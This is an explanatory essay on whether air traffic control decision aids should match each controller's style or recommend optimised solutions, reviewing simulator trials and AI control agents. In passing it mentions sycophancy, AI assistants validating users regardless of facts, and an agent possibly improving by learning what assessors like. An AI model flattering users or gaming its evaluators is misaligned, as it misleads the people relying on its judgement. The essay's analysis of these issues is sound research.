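# Should a decision aid match its user's style or offer a better solution?

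## The choice between familiar advice and better advice

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action, which a person may accept, change or reject. For example, navigation software recommends a route to a driver, and a conflict-resolution tool recommends a turn for an air traffic controller to order. The user usually has a settled way of doing the job. The designer can make the aid recommend roughly what the user would have done anyway, which is easy to understand and accept but may not improve the result much. Or the designer can make it recommend whatever scores highest on a stated objective, such as safety, delay or accuracy, but the user may reject that recommendation, and then it improves nothing.

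The question arose most sharply in air traffic control, where engineers had spent decades building aids that controllers often did not want. One proposed solution was to fit the advice to the individual controller, which researchers called strategic conformance. In *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, Westin (2017) argued for the idea at length and also listed many of its problems.

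### What the controller does

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between airports, as they climb, cruise and descend through one block of airspace, the controller's sector. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as keeping the aircraft apart, putting them in sequence and coordinating their handover. Two aircraft must typically be at least 5 nautical miles (a little over 9 kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and meeting either limit is enough. A conflict is a predicted loss of this separation. When a controller finds one, the aircraft may still be several minutes from their closest point of approach, where the distance between them will be smallest if they stay on their present paths.

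The controller resolves the conflict by changing an aircraft's heading, level or speed, and an advisory recommends a specific change, such as "turn this aircraft 15 degrees right". The European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL developed a program that produced advisories, CORA (the Controller Resolution Assistant), in the early 2000s. Flynn and Kauppinen (2003) explain in *CORA* that, for heading, level and speed separately, the program found the smallest change that would work and that the aircraft could fly. That minimum marked the edge of a space of workable paths, all of which had to lead back to the original route. The program then scored each path on a quality index and displayed the best path of each kind.

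Few such aids have reached the operations room. In *Solution Space Path Planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) attribute this to limited acceptance by controllers, which they blame on opaque reasoning, missing operational context and a poor fit with how controllers think and work. Westin cites URET, a conflict detection tool whose advice often arrived after controllers had spotted the conflict themselves. Controllers ended up using it to replace their flight strips and to amend routes.

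Controllers resist these solutions partly because of how they look. Kent and colleagues observe that controllers expect standard flows and tidy headings, while optimisers often produce paths that satisfy every mathematical constraint but look erratic or robotic. Such paths are also hard to give over the radio in standard phrases, a practical drawback that ought to count against the "optimal" path when solutions are scored. *Conflict Detection*, a reference article on controllers' practice, describes finding conflicts as arguably the most complex part of the job and resolving them as relatively straightforward. If that is right, controllers may also resist resolution aids because they feel least need of help with resolving conflicts.

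Control over the decision seems to matter as well, though the evidence is thin. EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) reports that ten controllers, six of them active, tried three versions of CORA in November 2002. Seven preferred the version that announced when solutions were available and let the controller open them, and three preferred the one that offered solutions only on request. Nobody preferred the automatic version, which displayed only the top-ranked solution and carried it out unless the controller rejected it in time. But the controllers could only watch the traffic, and their ratings of cooperation with the tool did not differ significantly between versions. EUROCONTROL also listed political motives and experimenter bias among the possible explanations for the results.

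A designer can also choose not to give advice. In 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced LORD, a display that draws on the idea of showing controllers which manoeuvres are safe and letting them choose. Such displays suit every style, but they do not necessarily make traffic more efficient. Zou and colleagues note that they often fail to produce the best solution, so research on advisories continues.

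### Two aircraft crossing at right angles

Westin uses two aircraft to show why a "best" solution is hard to name. Aircraft A and B are the same type, fly at the same speed and altitude, and approach a crossing point at right angles, with B on A's right. Unless someone acts, they will collide. Westin gives four solutions that change only headings: A turns to pass behind B, B turns to pass behind A, B turns to pass in front of A, or both turn slightly.

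The right-of-way rules of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, require the aircraft with the other on its right to give way, so they favour A passing behind B. Controllers often say they would turn one aircraft behind the other regardless of those rules, because this "set-and-forget" solution needs little monitoring. Others would turn both, which keeps each aircraft closer to its track and shares the burden more fairly. Sending B in front of A looks unreasonable because it adds miles and monitoring, but Westin still counts it as viable.

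The example comes without numbers, and the geometry is simple enough to supply some. Let both aircraft be D = 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and flying at 480 knots, so that they are five minutes away from it. The distance between them is √2 × D, about 57 miles. Because their speeds are equal, turning one aircraft away from the collision by an angle α swings the direction of their relative motion by half of α, and the closest point of approach grows from zero to

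√2 × D × sin(α/2).

A turn of about 10 degrees by one aircraft produces the required 5 miles of separation. If both aircraft turn right, about 5 degrees each is enough. The table assumes each aircraft returns to its route at the same angle after the closest approach, and it leaves out wind and the small extra margin needed for the turn back.

| Solution | Turn | Extra distance, both aircraft together | Time to closest approach |
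|---|---|---|---|
| A passes behind B | A, 10° right | 1.1 miles | 4.6 minutes |
| B passes behind A | B, 10° left | 1.1 miles | 4.6 minutes |
| B passes in front of A | B, 10° right | 1.4 miles | 5.5 minutes |
| Both turn | 5° right each | 0.6 miles | 5.0 minutes |

Turning both aircraft adds little more than half as much distance as the next best solution and splits it evenly, but it requires instructing two crews and putting two aircraft back on course. Suppose an aid scores each solution by its extra miles plus a penalty of k miles for each aircraft it turns, with lower scores being better. Turning A behind B then scores 1.1 + k and turning both scores 0.6 + 2k, so turning A alone is better once k exceeds about half a mile. The geometry doesn't determine k. If the aid also counts minutes of monitoring, passing behind becomes more favorable. If it counts right of way, turning A behind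 B ranks above turning B behind A. Only turning B in front of A ranks poorly in all these cases, and even that could become preferable if a third aircraft were in the way of the other solutions.

CORA's designers faced the same difficulty with more terms in the sum. Flynn and Kauppinen considered several indicators for the quality index, including trajectory length, time difference, the coordination required, the number of instructions and the number of conflicts solved, and they called for further work on the values. "Better advice" therefore has to mean advice that scores higher than the user's choice on a stated objective with stated weights. A controller who rejects the top-ranked advisory may be making a mistake or may prefer a different value of k.

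### Matching the answer and matching the reasoning

Westin defines strategic conformance as how closely a decision aid's problem-solving style resembles that of the individual user. Style includes both the solution (the product) and the reasoning behind it (the process). In air traffic control, the product might be turning aircraft A behind aircraft B, and the process might be reasoning that A is slower and should therefore give way. An aid can match a controller on one and not the other. It might recommend the controller's usual turn because it saves fuel, which the controller hadn't considered, or it might apply the controller's own rule and arrive at a different turn.

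The user of a decision aid sees its solution but not the process that produced it. In *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2011) included the automation's "underlying processes" in their definition, but acknowledged in a footnote that outward similarity does not mean the processes are similar. They added that people dealing with other people are in the same position. Westin's thesis accordingly refers to the *apparent* operations behind a solution, which is a weaker claim. A controller who receives a familiar turn will probably assume that the automation chose it for familiar reasons, and may be wrong.

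Westin thought the two kinds of match suited different problems. Some problems have no "gold standard", an agreed criterion that picks out one best answer. The right-angle crossing is like this once the aircraft are safely separated. The human is then the best judge of a decision's quality, so an aid that matches the product loses little and gains speed, a lighter workload and a user who is willing to use it. Where an agreed criterion does exist, copying the controller's answers would be wasteful because some of them will be measurably wrong. An aid that matches the process would weigh the controller's criteria as the controller does, but more accurately and without lapses. Westin expected performance to rise more here. This assumes the controller's criteria are sound. If the controller gives too little weight to something important, the aid will consistently do the same.

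Either kind of match requires people to make consistent choices that differ from other people's. A controller who solved the same conflict at random would have no style to match, and if all controllers agreed, one aid would suit everybody. CORA was a compromise between matching each controller and offering the best solution. Its designers built a library of controllers' strategies and looked for around four solutions per conflict that they estimated would suit at least 80% of controllers. In small trials, controllers spent a long time searching the list for a solution they liked, and those in Lisbon favoured turns while those in Malmö favoured changes of flight level. Later designers could choose between a personal model, which learns from one user's past choices, a group model, which learns from many users' choices, and an optimised model, which optimises for a stated objective without using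 anyone's choices. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes trials with 35 controllers that compared all three.

A turn is not right just because the controller would have chosen it, but matching and merit are easily confused. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which comes from a project that built an individually tuned aid, sorts such systems into a grid in which a highly conformal one is "doing the right thing" and a less conformal one "a strange thing". Yet a turn that is strange to one controller may be routine for a colleague.

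### Should an aid solve problems the way controllers do?

In 2002, before anyone proposed fitting advice to individuals, Kirwan and Flynn listed the arguments for and against aids that use controllers' strategies in general. The list was part of the work on CORA, and Westin reproduces it.

One argument for an aid that behaves like a good controller is that it will make reasonable suggestions and so earn trust. Its user can also quickly work out why it made a suggestion. Controllers have long used its strategies successfully, and they will more easily notice when something is wrong with the system.

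On the other hand, if an aid's solutions come from controllers, the automation offers no advantage. Controllers may also differ too much for any single strategy to fit them all. Their expertise is hard to extract because experts cannot readily explain it. Finally, the aid will make the same mistakes as the controller.

Fitting the aid to one person partly addresses the worries about diversity and extraction, since such an aid needs no common strategy and can use records of what a controller did instead of explanations of why. The complaints that the aid adds nothing and that it repeats mistakes are more serious, because they would hold even if the engineering worked perfectly. The hope that controllers will notice a failure is in tension with the fear that the aid will share their mistakes, but both can be right. When an aid resembles its user, any departure from habit stands out, but a mistake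 that is part of the habit looks normal.

Westin would deal with mistakes by using only good practice. Designers can identify poor strategies and leave them out, and a model of expert judgement can apply the expert's criteria more consistently than the expert does. Westin's examples of good practice are sensible. They are acting early and with wide margins when the sector is busy, letting a situation develop when it is quiet, and turning the slower aircraft behind the faster. But somebody has to decide which strategies are poor, using a standard other than the user's approval. The more strategies the designers leave out, the less the aid matches any particular user. Westin also grants that models of experts cannot account for cues outside their scope and often lose accuracy as the number of variables grows.

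The argument for an aid that merely repeats what the controller would have done is that it offers speed and reliability, and reduces workload by sparing the controller the work of finding a solution. This is fairly convincing for a crowded sector, provided that checking a solution takes less time than producing one. Kirwan and Flynn thought it would, because a controller can evaluate a familiar solution rapidly. But a controller who checks an answer quickly because it looks familiar may also check it less thoroughly.

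Westin's most ambitious reply is that the aid should match the controller's style without copying the controller's solution. It would recommend something the controller had not foreseen but that fits how the controller works. If engineers could build this, much of the conflict between familiar and better advice would disappear. This is also the idea furthest from being tested. Westin's experiments showed controllers recordings of their own solutions as if a machine had produced them, and controllers on the whole accepted these more often than a colleague's solutions. Because the recordings only repeated solutions the controllers had already given, the experiments did not test whether controllers would recognise their own style in a new one.

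Westin holds that a conformal aid should recommend a different solution, and explain why, when matching its user would be unsafe. In such cases, Westin expects the nonconformal advice to be more valuable. Westin also suggests that conformance may matter mostly at the start. An aid could match its users until they accept it, then gradually move towards better strategies and teach users about them.

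Westin concedes in the thesis that conformance may raise acceptance and trust regardless of how good the underlying strategy is, so that "the perceived 'good' behavior of automation can conceal poor performance". Users may come to expect too much of the aid, and their trust may collapse when it fails. Westin left the matter for further research. The experiments in the thesis could not have shown whether conformance makes users more likely to accept bad advice, because every advisory was safe and over-reliance was outside their scope.

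### Three charges to test

Critics of matching can raise three objections. Each is a claim about what happens when people use conformal aids, and any of them could be false.

Entrenchment occurs when a habit persists because the aid keeps recommending it. A controller who always turns both aircraft is advised to do so, and never sees the case for turning only one. Even a safe habit can cause trouble, because controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, so they need to understand what a colleague was doing and why. Westin accepts that personalised aids may make this harder. If conformal advice entrenches habits, practice should change more slowly under it than under better advice. But it may not, since people who reject better advice without considering it may learn nothing from it.

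One objection to an aid that matches its user's style is that it returns the user's own mistakes as recommendations. If a controller tends to overlook traffic behind the crossing point, a model of that controller's past choices could recommend a turn into that traffic. An average score cannot settle this objection, because an aid may do well overall and still fail on exactly the cases where its user fails. The answer depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap, and that depends on whether the user's mistakes recur in the same direction or vary from one occasion to the next.

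The third charge is that matching weakens the aid as an independent check, meaning a second judgement whose errors are unrelated to the user's. When a conformal aid agrees with its user, the agreement may show only that the copy is accurate, yet the user may take it as confirmation. People make a related complaint about sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to validate their users when the facts do not warrant it. One reason to doubt the charge comes from a 1987 study by Fuld, Liu and Wickens, from which Westin took the replay method. Operators in that study attributed faults to the automation more readily than to themselves, even though the "automation" was a disguised replay of their own work. Users may therefore examine a familiar answer more closely when they believe it came from a machine. The charge holds if users catch fewer bad advisories when the bad ones resemble their own decisions.

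## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers

MUFASA, a European research project on future air traffic automation, ran the first direct test of strategic conformance. Earlier tools such as CORA could not guarantee solutions that matched a particular controller's, so the MUFASA researchers used recorded solutions instead of an algorithm. In the first week, sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland resolved conflicts by hand. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning those solutions into advisories. In the fourth week, the same controllers were given the same conflicts again, with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but also safe solution.

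Westin reports that the researchers disguised each scenario by rotating the traffic picture, renaming the points where aircraft entered and left, and adding aircraft that had nothing to do with the conflict. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. The task was rather artificial, however. Each scenario was a two-minute vignette that ran at four times normal speed. There was no wind, and every aircraft stayed at one flight level, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. The display also coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict, which made it easy to see whether an advisory was safe.

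Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. They accepted 192 of 256 replays of their own solutions (75.0%) and 145 of 256 replays of colleagues' solutions (56.6%). They also agreed more with their own solutions and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 seconds for colleagues' solutions.

Traffic level affected acceptance about as much as authorship did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suspects that controllers who were short of time did not fully evaluate the advisories. If so, controllers check conformal advice least carefully in busy traffic, when the time it saves is most valuable.

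### What the replays left untested

MUFASA compared two safe solutions, the controller's own and a colleague's, but the researchers didn't score either for delay, distance or any other objective. There was no reason to think the colleague's different solution was better, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when an aid offers an improvement. The researchers also told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. The aid never failed, so the experiment didn't test whether controllers would catch bad advice.

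The geometry of the conflicts is another reason to doubt that the 18-point gap shows a preference for one's own style. Westin notes that in every conflict it favoured some solutions over others, for example because they took the aircraft less far off course. A later analysis found that in conflicts of this kind, most controllers agreed on which aircraft should pass behind which. A controller's own solution was therefore more likely than a colleague's contrasting one to be the popular choice.

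Suppose there are two solutions and 70% of controllers choose the same one. Then 70% of the own-solution replays show the popular solution, compared with 30% of the colleagues' replays. If everybody liked the popular solution better, the own-solution replays would be accepted more often for that reason alone. For this preference to explain the whole gap, controllers would have to accept the popular solution 46 percentage points more often than the other, which seems like a lot. So popularity probably explains only part of the effect. A cleaner test would have included a third kind of advisory showing the solution most controllers preferred, as a later project did.

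### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most surprised that controllers rejected solutions they had chosen a few weeks earlier a quarter of the time, 64 times in all. Controllers also took longer to reject a colleague's solution (7.2 seconds) than their own (6.0 seconds), although Westin had expected them to reject a colleague's quickly because the mismatch would be obvious. Westin's explanation is that some of the "conformal" advisories did not really match the controller's style, because the controller had learned something in the meantime or had never been consistent.

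Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) studied this with fourteen Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered three explanations: controllers might be inconsistent, they might distrust advice from machines, or the display might have made the advice hard to understand.

The experiments on distrust and on the display were too small to settle much. Five experienced controllers received advisories labelled as coming either from automation or from another controller. They accepted 19 out of 20, a rate too high to show whether the label mattered, and some admitted to accepting advice that they disagreed with. Nine trainees tried two versions of the display, which made no difference to acceptance. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%). This difference is in the same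 direction as MUFASA's, but it was not statistically significant.

The experienced controllers rated the same solutions as more similar to their own when the solutions were labelled as human than when they were labelled as automated. With so few people this is only a hint, but it suggests that saying "this is how I would have done it" can be partly a way of expressing approval.

The evidence on consistency is better. All fourteen controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between so they would not notice the repetition. The researchers compared the four solutions in several ways.

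| What the researchers compared | Controllers with a consistent pattern, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Which aircraft the controller turned | 4 chose A, 2 chose B |
| Direction of the turn | 7 right, 1 left |
| Aircraft and direction together | 3 turned the same aircraft right |
| Whether the controller turned one aircraft or both | 4 turned both |
| Which aircraft ended up behind | 7 put A behind B, 1 put B behind A |
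| Where the aircraft turned first went | 7 behind the other, 4 in front |

Whether a controller looks consistent depends on how specifically their decisions are described. Very few controllers repeated the same turn by the same aircraft, but most repeated a more general choice, such as always taking the aircraft they had picked behind the other one. Westin's thesis, which pooled these data with MUFASA's, also found that controllers were consistent about whether to pass in front or behind and whether to move one aircraft or two, but inconsistent about turning left or right and the exact heading.

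The standard for consistency was fairly loose. Every controller met it on at least one description in at least three of the four attempts. Someone who tossed a coin each time would get three or four matching results 62.5% of the time, and the chance of doing so on at least one of several descriptions would be higher. The finding that ten of the fourteen controllers were consistent on some description all four times is more persuasive, because four coin tosses would all match only one time in eight for any single description.

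These findings also cast doubt on how MUFASA defined a match. Its researchers classified an advisory as conformal by which aircraft it moved, whether it changed heading or speed, and in which direction, but controllers tend to vary in details such as direction. An aid that reproduces a left turn from last month may be repeating an arbitrary choice. Matching only the broader solution, such as moving one aircraft behind the other, would be more stable and would leave the aid free to calculate which aircraft should turn and by how much. This would be a useful compromise between familiar and better advice, because an optimiser could improve the details on which controllers have no settled preference without annoying them.

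Asking controllers about their style may not work either. Seven of the fourteen consistently sent aircraft A behind B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve this conflict, none of them said A behind B, and four said B behind A.

### Personal, group and optimised advice in Italy and Sweden

MAHALO, a later European project involving several of the same researchers, replaced the recordings with models. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) report its two trials in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They count 34 controllers, though *Learning for Air Traffic Management* gives 35 in one place and 36 in another. They dropped two because of faulty data and analysed eighteen in Italy, who averaged 21 years in the job, and fourteen in Sweden, who averaged 16.5.

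Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, each presented six times in disguised form. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled the routine work and issued an advisory whenever it found a conflict. The advisory came from a personal, group or optimised model, with one of three levels of explanation: a line showing the advised heading, the line plus a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both plus text giving the separation the advisory aimed for. Every controller saw all nine combinations of model and explanation in each of two conflicts, with the aircraft's paths meeting at 68 degrees in one and 134 degrees in the other.

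Besides accepting or refusing an advisory, the controllers could change the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or give it a new level. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft, which the Italian version did not allow.

| Trial and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings | What controllers usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
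| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group | Took optimised advice as given, nudged the other two |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference between models | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | Took personal advice as given, often nudged optimised advice, often nudged or reversed group advice |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | Took personal and group advice as given, often nudged or reversed optimised advice |

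The table doesn't show a general preference for personal advice. Agreement was higher for personal advice than for optimised advice in one of the four cases and lower in another. The researchers reported no significant difference in the other two. Acceptance is harder to interpret because the main test compared all nine combinations of model and explanation at once, and few follow-up comparisons between particular models were significant.

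Some of the other measures favoured personal advice. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, workload ratings rose as the advice became less personal, although the difference between personal and optimised advice was not significant on its own. The paper concludes that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, describes the effects as not going in a uniform direction, which fits the data better.

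The results for the Italian 68-degree conflict are the hardest to reconcile with strategic conformance. Controllers agreed with the optimised advice more than with the personal advice and changed it less, moving the separation by 0.5 miles on average, compared with 1.6 miles for personal advice. They also rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution, even though the personal advice came from a model of their own solutions. This difference was significant with the simplest display.

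Part of the explanation is that the personal models were poor. The researchers had meant to train a neural network on each controller's choices, but 36 conflicts per person turned out to be too few. Instead they looked for a pattern in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict and wrote the personal model from that. A few controllers solved the conflict in much the same way all six times, but most varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn and the separation. These controllers may have had no clear pattern, and the "personal" advisory was a solution they used only some of the time.

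The personal advisories could not represent every style. According to CORDIS, all the advisories moved only one aircraft, so controllers who prefer to turn both aircraft slightly never received advice in their own style. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with twelve novices in which models trained on each person's data predicted choices better than group models, and were most accurate for the most consistent people. Personal models therefore still have promise, but they need more data and more consistent users than MAHALO had.

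Controllers may also rate a solution as similar to their own because they approve of it, as the results for the human and automated labels hinted. Those who liked an early, modest turn may have decided that they would have done the same.

### What "optimised" meant

The optimised model differed between the two sites. At both, a learning program adjusted the settings of an existing algorithm that treats aircraft as if they repelled each other and were attracted to their destinations. The program was designed to avoid losses of separation while deviating as little as possible from the planned path. The researchers gave it different options at each site for how far ahead to look and how much separation to aim for. In Italy, the optimised model recommended turns of around 15 degrees, 20 seconds into the scenario, with less separation than most controllers used. In Sweden, its intervention came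 at 96 to 114 seconds, later than in most of the personal models, and its target was more than 10 miles of separation.

Ten miles is twice the required minimum, which is strange for advice meant to keep deviations small. In the right-angle example from the previous section, sending A behind B with 5 miles of separation added 1.1 miles to A's route. Aiming for 10 miles takes a turn of about 20 degrees and adds 4.2 miles, nearly four times as much, and waiting longer before turning would require a sharper turn. The Swedish conflicts had other angles and other traffic around them, so these figures apply only roughly. But unless a third aircraft was in the way, a controller who reduced the separation was probably shortening the flight.

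In the 134-degree conflict, the Swedish controllers whose usual margins were furthest from the advised one cut the separation by a median of 3.2 miles when given the fullest explanation. The "optimised" advice may well have been worse than the controllers' own solutions on the objective the researchers had set for it. The Swedish results therefore cannot show that controllers reject better advice, since the controllers may have changed this advice because they noticed it was not very good.

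The published results do not settle this because they leave out the extra distance flown. The seven measures were acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and the change that controllers made to the separation. None of them covers distance, delay or fuel, so the trials show how controllers responded to three kinds of advice but not which kind was best for the flights. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* recommends that developers check personalised aids against operational performance targets, because an aid that copies a controller could make the system suboptimal. It also argues that letting controllers edit the advice is worth the "(slight) performance decrements" when their edits make an optimal solution worse, but none of the seven measures supports the word "slight".

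### The separation a controller prefers

Westin and colleagues found that the match between a controller's usual margin and the separation that the optimised advice aimed for predicted the controller's response to that advice better than the name of the model did. In the manual session, controllers' average separations had tended to fall into two clusters, one wide and one tight, so the researchers divided the controllers at each site into halves according to how close this match was.

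Controllers in the half whose margins were closer to the advice generally responded better to it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, they accepted the optimised advice more readily, and the median change they made to its separation was zero, compared with 2.6 miles in the other half. Across all measures, conflicts and levels of explanation, 11 of the 84 possible comparisons between the halves were significant, while chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the 11 favoured the closer half, so the pattern is probably real, though any single result could be due to chance.

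This may also help explain why controllers did not generally respond better to advice that was better explained, as the researchers had expected. If anything, the data leaned the other way. The fullest explanation stated the target separation, so controllers could see whether the advice suited them. In the 68-degree conflict, the Italian controllers whose margins were further from the advice agreed with it more than the others did when they saw the simplest display. When the text was added, they agreed with it less than the others, although that difference was not significant. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers make an informed decision, whether or not that increases agreement.

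Much of what looked like a controller's style may therefore be just the distance he or she prefers to keep between two aircraft. This fits the Italian 68-degree result fairly well. The optimised advice there was a modest, early turn, and many controllers found it acceptable even though the model had not been trained on their choices.

### An American test that measured the flights

The Federal Aviation Administration had tested resolution advisories some years earlier and did record what happened to the aircraft. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), twelve certified controllers worked simulated high-altitude sectors near Kansas City. During each 50-minute run, traffic rose from 30% to 150% of the level that normally triggers a warning for a sector. The tool, which was not tailored to individual controllers,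 proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as the controller began to enter an instruction.

All twelve controllers rated the tool as useful, though some found it less so when they were very busy, which is when they would most need help. The advisories did not change workload, the time aircraft spent in the sector or the distance they flew. Fewer short-term conflict alerts occurred when the tool was available, which suggests that controllers were dealing with conflicts earlier. The controllers said they had not had enough training, and their workload ratings fell more steeply from day to day with the tool than without it. Hah and colleagues think a longer experiment would have shown a benefit, but the decline in ratings could also have levelled off.

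The controllers did reject one kind of advice. Aircraft normally fly at different levels depending on their direction of travel, and the tool sometimes presented a level for the wrong direction as the optimal resolution. The controllers ignored it and picked another level, which took extra time. Their preference was an airspace rule that was missing from the tool's objective. A model of their past choices would probably have learned the rule without anybody writing it down, which is an advantage of learning from users. The designers could also have fixed the problem by adding the rule to the optimiser, which is roughly what Hah and colleagues recommend.

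The trial shows that controllers can like an aid that was not tailored to any of them, and that their liking it does not make flights shorter. It does not show whether personalised advice would have worked better, because it compared the tool only with having no advisories.

### Judging machines by the standards for trainees

British researchers recently tried another way of judging a machine's solutions, by having instructors mark them. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the basic course that NATS, the main British air traffic service, gives its trainees. The agents they tested are not decision aids, because they control simulated traffic directly, but the question of what counts as good controlling would also apply to an aid's advice.

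Each agent handled three 30-minute exercises. Instructors wrote reports on its safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and a certified assessor used the reports to rate each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The marking seems reasonably reliable. When at least seven instructors independently marked the same 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, and they marked agents about as consistently as trainees.

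One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers and instructors. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. In January 2025, assessors rated Hawk unsatisfactory in all four areas. Falcon passed only in coordination, where its designers had made the required exit conditions a constraint. But Hawk scored higher than Falcon on controlling in the individual exercises, which Carvell and colleagues attributed to Hawk's more recognisable techniques. Falcon was more likely to seek highly optimised paths than orderly, repeatable ones. Hawk passed every area except safety in August 2025, after its developers revised it in response to the assessors' comments.

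The assessors' norm that a controller must *ensure* separation is a better measure of safety than a count of violations. Falcon never lost separation in its exercises, so it would have scored perfectly on a count of violations, but the assessors failed it because in several situations it had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If an agent plans to issue a second instruction in three minutes, separation depends on the radio, the pilot and the weather. Hawk had the same fault, with six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

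There are other things that assessment by human norms can miss, or get wrong:

- Some norms, such as the preference for "set-and-forget" solutions, exist because people have limited attention. A machine that can watch every aircraft all the time has less need of them, but an instructor may still mark it down for doing something else.
- A mark for technique doesn't tell us what the technique costs. The results contain no comparison of distance or delay, so Falcon's unusual paths could have been much shorter or no shorter at all.
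- The assessors share a training tradition with the experts whose rules went into Hawk. If that tradition contains a mistake, Hawk may repeat it and the assessors may see nothing wrong.
- Hawk's developers revised it using the assessors' reports, and then the same kind of assessment measured the improvement, apparently on the same three exercises. Some of the gain may be a matter of learning what assessors like.

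An agent could instead take its strategies from controllers and test them in simulation. Kent and colleagues describe such an agent, Agent Mallard, designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes on either side. This limits the choices to lanes, levels and speeds. When Mallard predicts a conflict, it goes through a ranked list of controllers' strategies, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or having one climb while the other descends. It then simulates the whole sector with the change included, under different winds, with slow pilot responses, and with a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If a new conflict appears, it tries something else.

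Mallard's suggestions should therefore look familiar, though they don't have to look familiar to be accepted as safe. The simulated loss of contact is also close to the assessors' idea of ensuring separation, in a form a computer can check. Mallard is limited to solutions that are on the list or can be combined from it. So far it has had preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers and tests in simplified scenarios. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), the project behind all three agents aims to run a live shadow trial of a sector. In such a trial, an agent makes decisions about real traffic, but its instructions don't reach the aircraft. Researchers could then compare its distances and margins with those of the controllers on duty.

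### Letting controllers tune the aid

The MAHALO researchers ended up less in favour of copying controllers than the project's starting point might suggest. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* says that fully personalised advice should not be the main objective. The aid should optimise, adapt its solution to the individual where that is feasible and appropriate, and explain its advice when it goes against the individual's preference. To do this, Westin and colleagues propose keeping the optimiser and letting controllers set a few of its parameters within limits. The separation margin is their leading candidate.

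In the right-angle example, the aid would look for the path that adds the least distance while keeping the aircraft at least *s* miles apart, and the controller would choose *s*. Raising *s* from 5 miles to 7 doubles the distance that passing behind adds, from 1.1 miles to 2.2. A designer could forbid settings below the legal minimum plus a buffer, and could also cap the setting to prevent 10-mile margins in a busy sector. The penalty for each aircraft turned could be a second setting.

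Estimating a controller's average margin takes far fewer examples than building a personal model of their whole pattern of choices, and the average can be steady even when the controller turns left one day and right the next. The aid can also display the effect of a preference, such as that two more miles of separation will add 1.1 miles to this flight. A model that imitates the controller would build the same preference into every advisory without anyone having decided on it. If a controller's margins are a bad habit, a supervisor can see the setting and change it.

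Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. Zou and colleagues developed a planner that finds a conflict-free path through a Dutch sector in under 4 milliseconds on average, and they extended it to trade off delay against separation between aircraft. At that speed, a controller could move a slider and watch the advised path change.

Deciding what to make adjustable is difficult. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* notes that preferences differ in kind as well as degree, so the choice of aircraft matters to some controllers and not to others. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, warn that the parameters designers use to define an optimal solution may be the wrong ones for a particular operational situation. A slider for separation would not have helped the American controllers whose tool offered the wrong flight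 levels, because it would not have added the missing rule. Each extra setting would make the aid more flexible, but it would also have to be maintained and handed over to the next controller, who may want it set differently.

The setting also needs a starting value. Controllers could choose it themselves, but the Swedish controllers' account of how they would solve a conflict did not match what they had done. The aid could instead learn it from their corrections. MAHALO's controllers were in effect already adjusting individual advisories when they made small changes to a heading, and the average of those changes would be a reasonable first guess. However, it would also include corrections that controllers made in haste or for reasons specific to one conflict. Zou and colleagues did not test their planner with users, and the MAHALO trials had no lasting setting for separation, so there is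 no evidence yet on whether controllers would choose a sensible value or how often they would change it.

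## Calculating when familiar advice gives the better result

To choose between familiar and better advice, a designer needs to know how often users will accept each and how much each would improve the result. A simple formula combines the two:

expected gain = probability of acceptance × improvement over what the user would have done

The formula assumes that a user who rejects the advice uses their usual solution instead. A perfect replay of that solution therefore has an expected gain of zero, however often people accept it. MUFASA's controllers accepted 75% of replays, but the flights would have been no shorter if they had accepted all of them. Any benefit from replays must come from saved time, a lighter workload, or trust that makes the user more willing to accept better advice later.

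### How far to go towards the better solution

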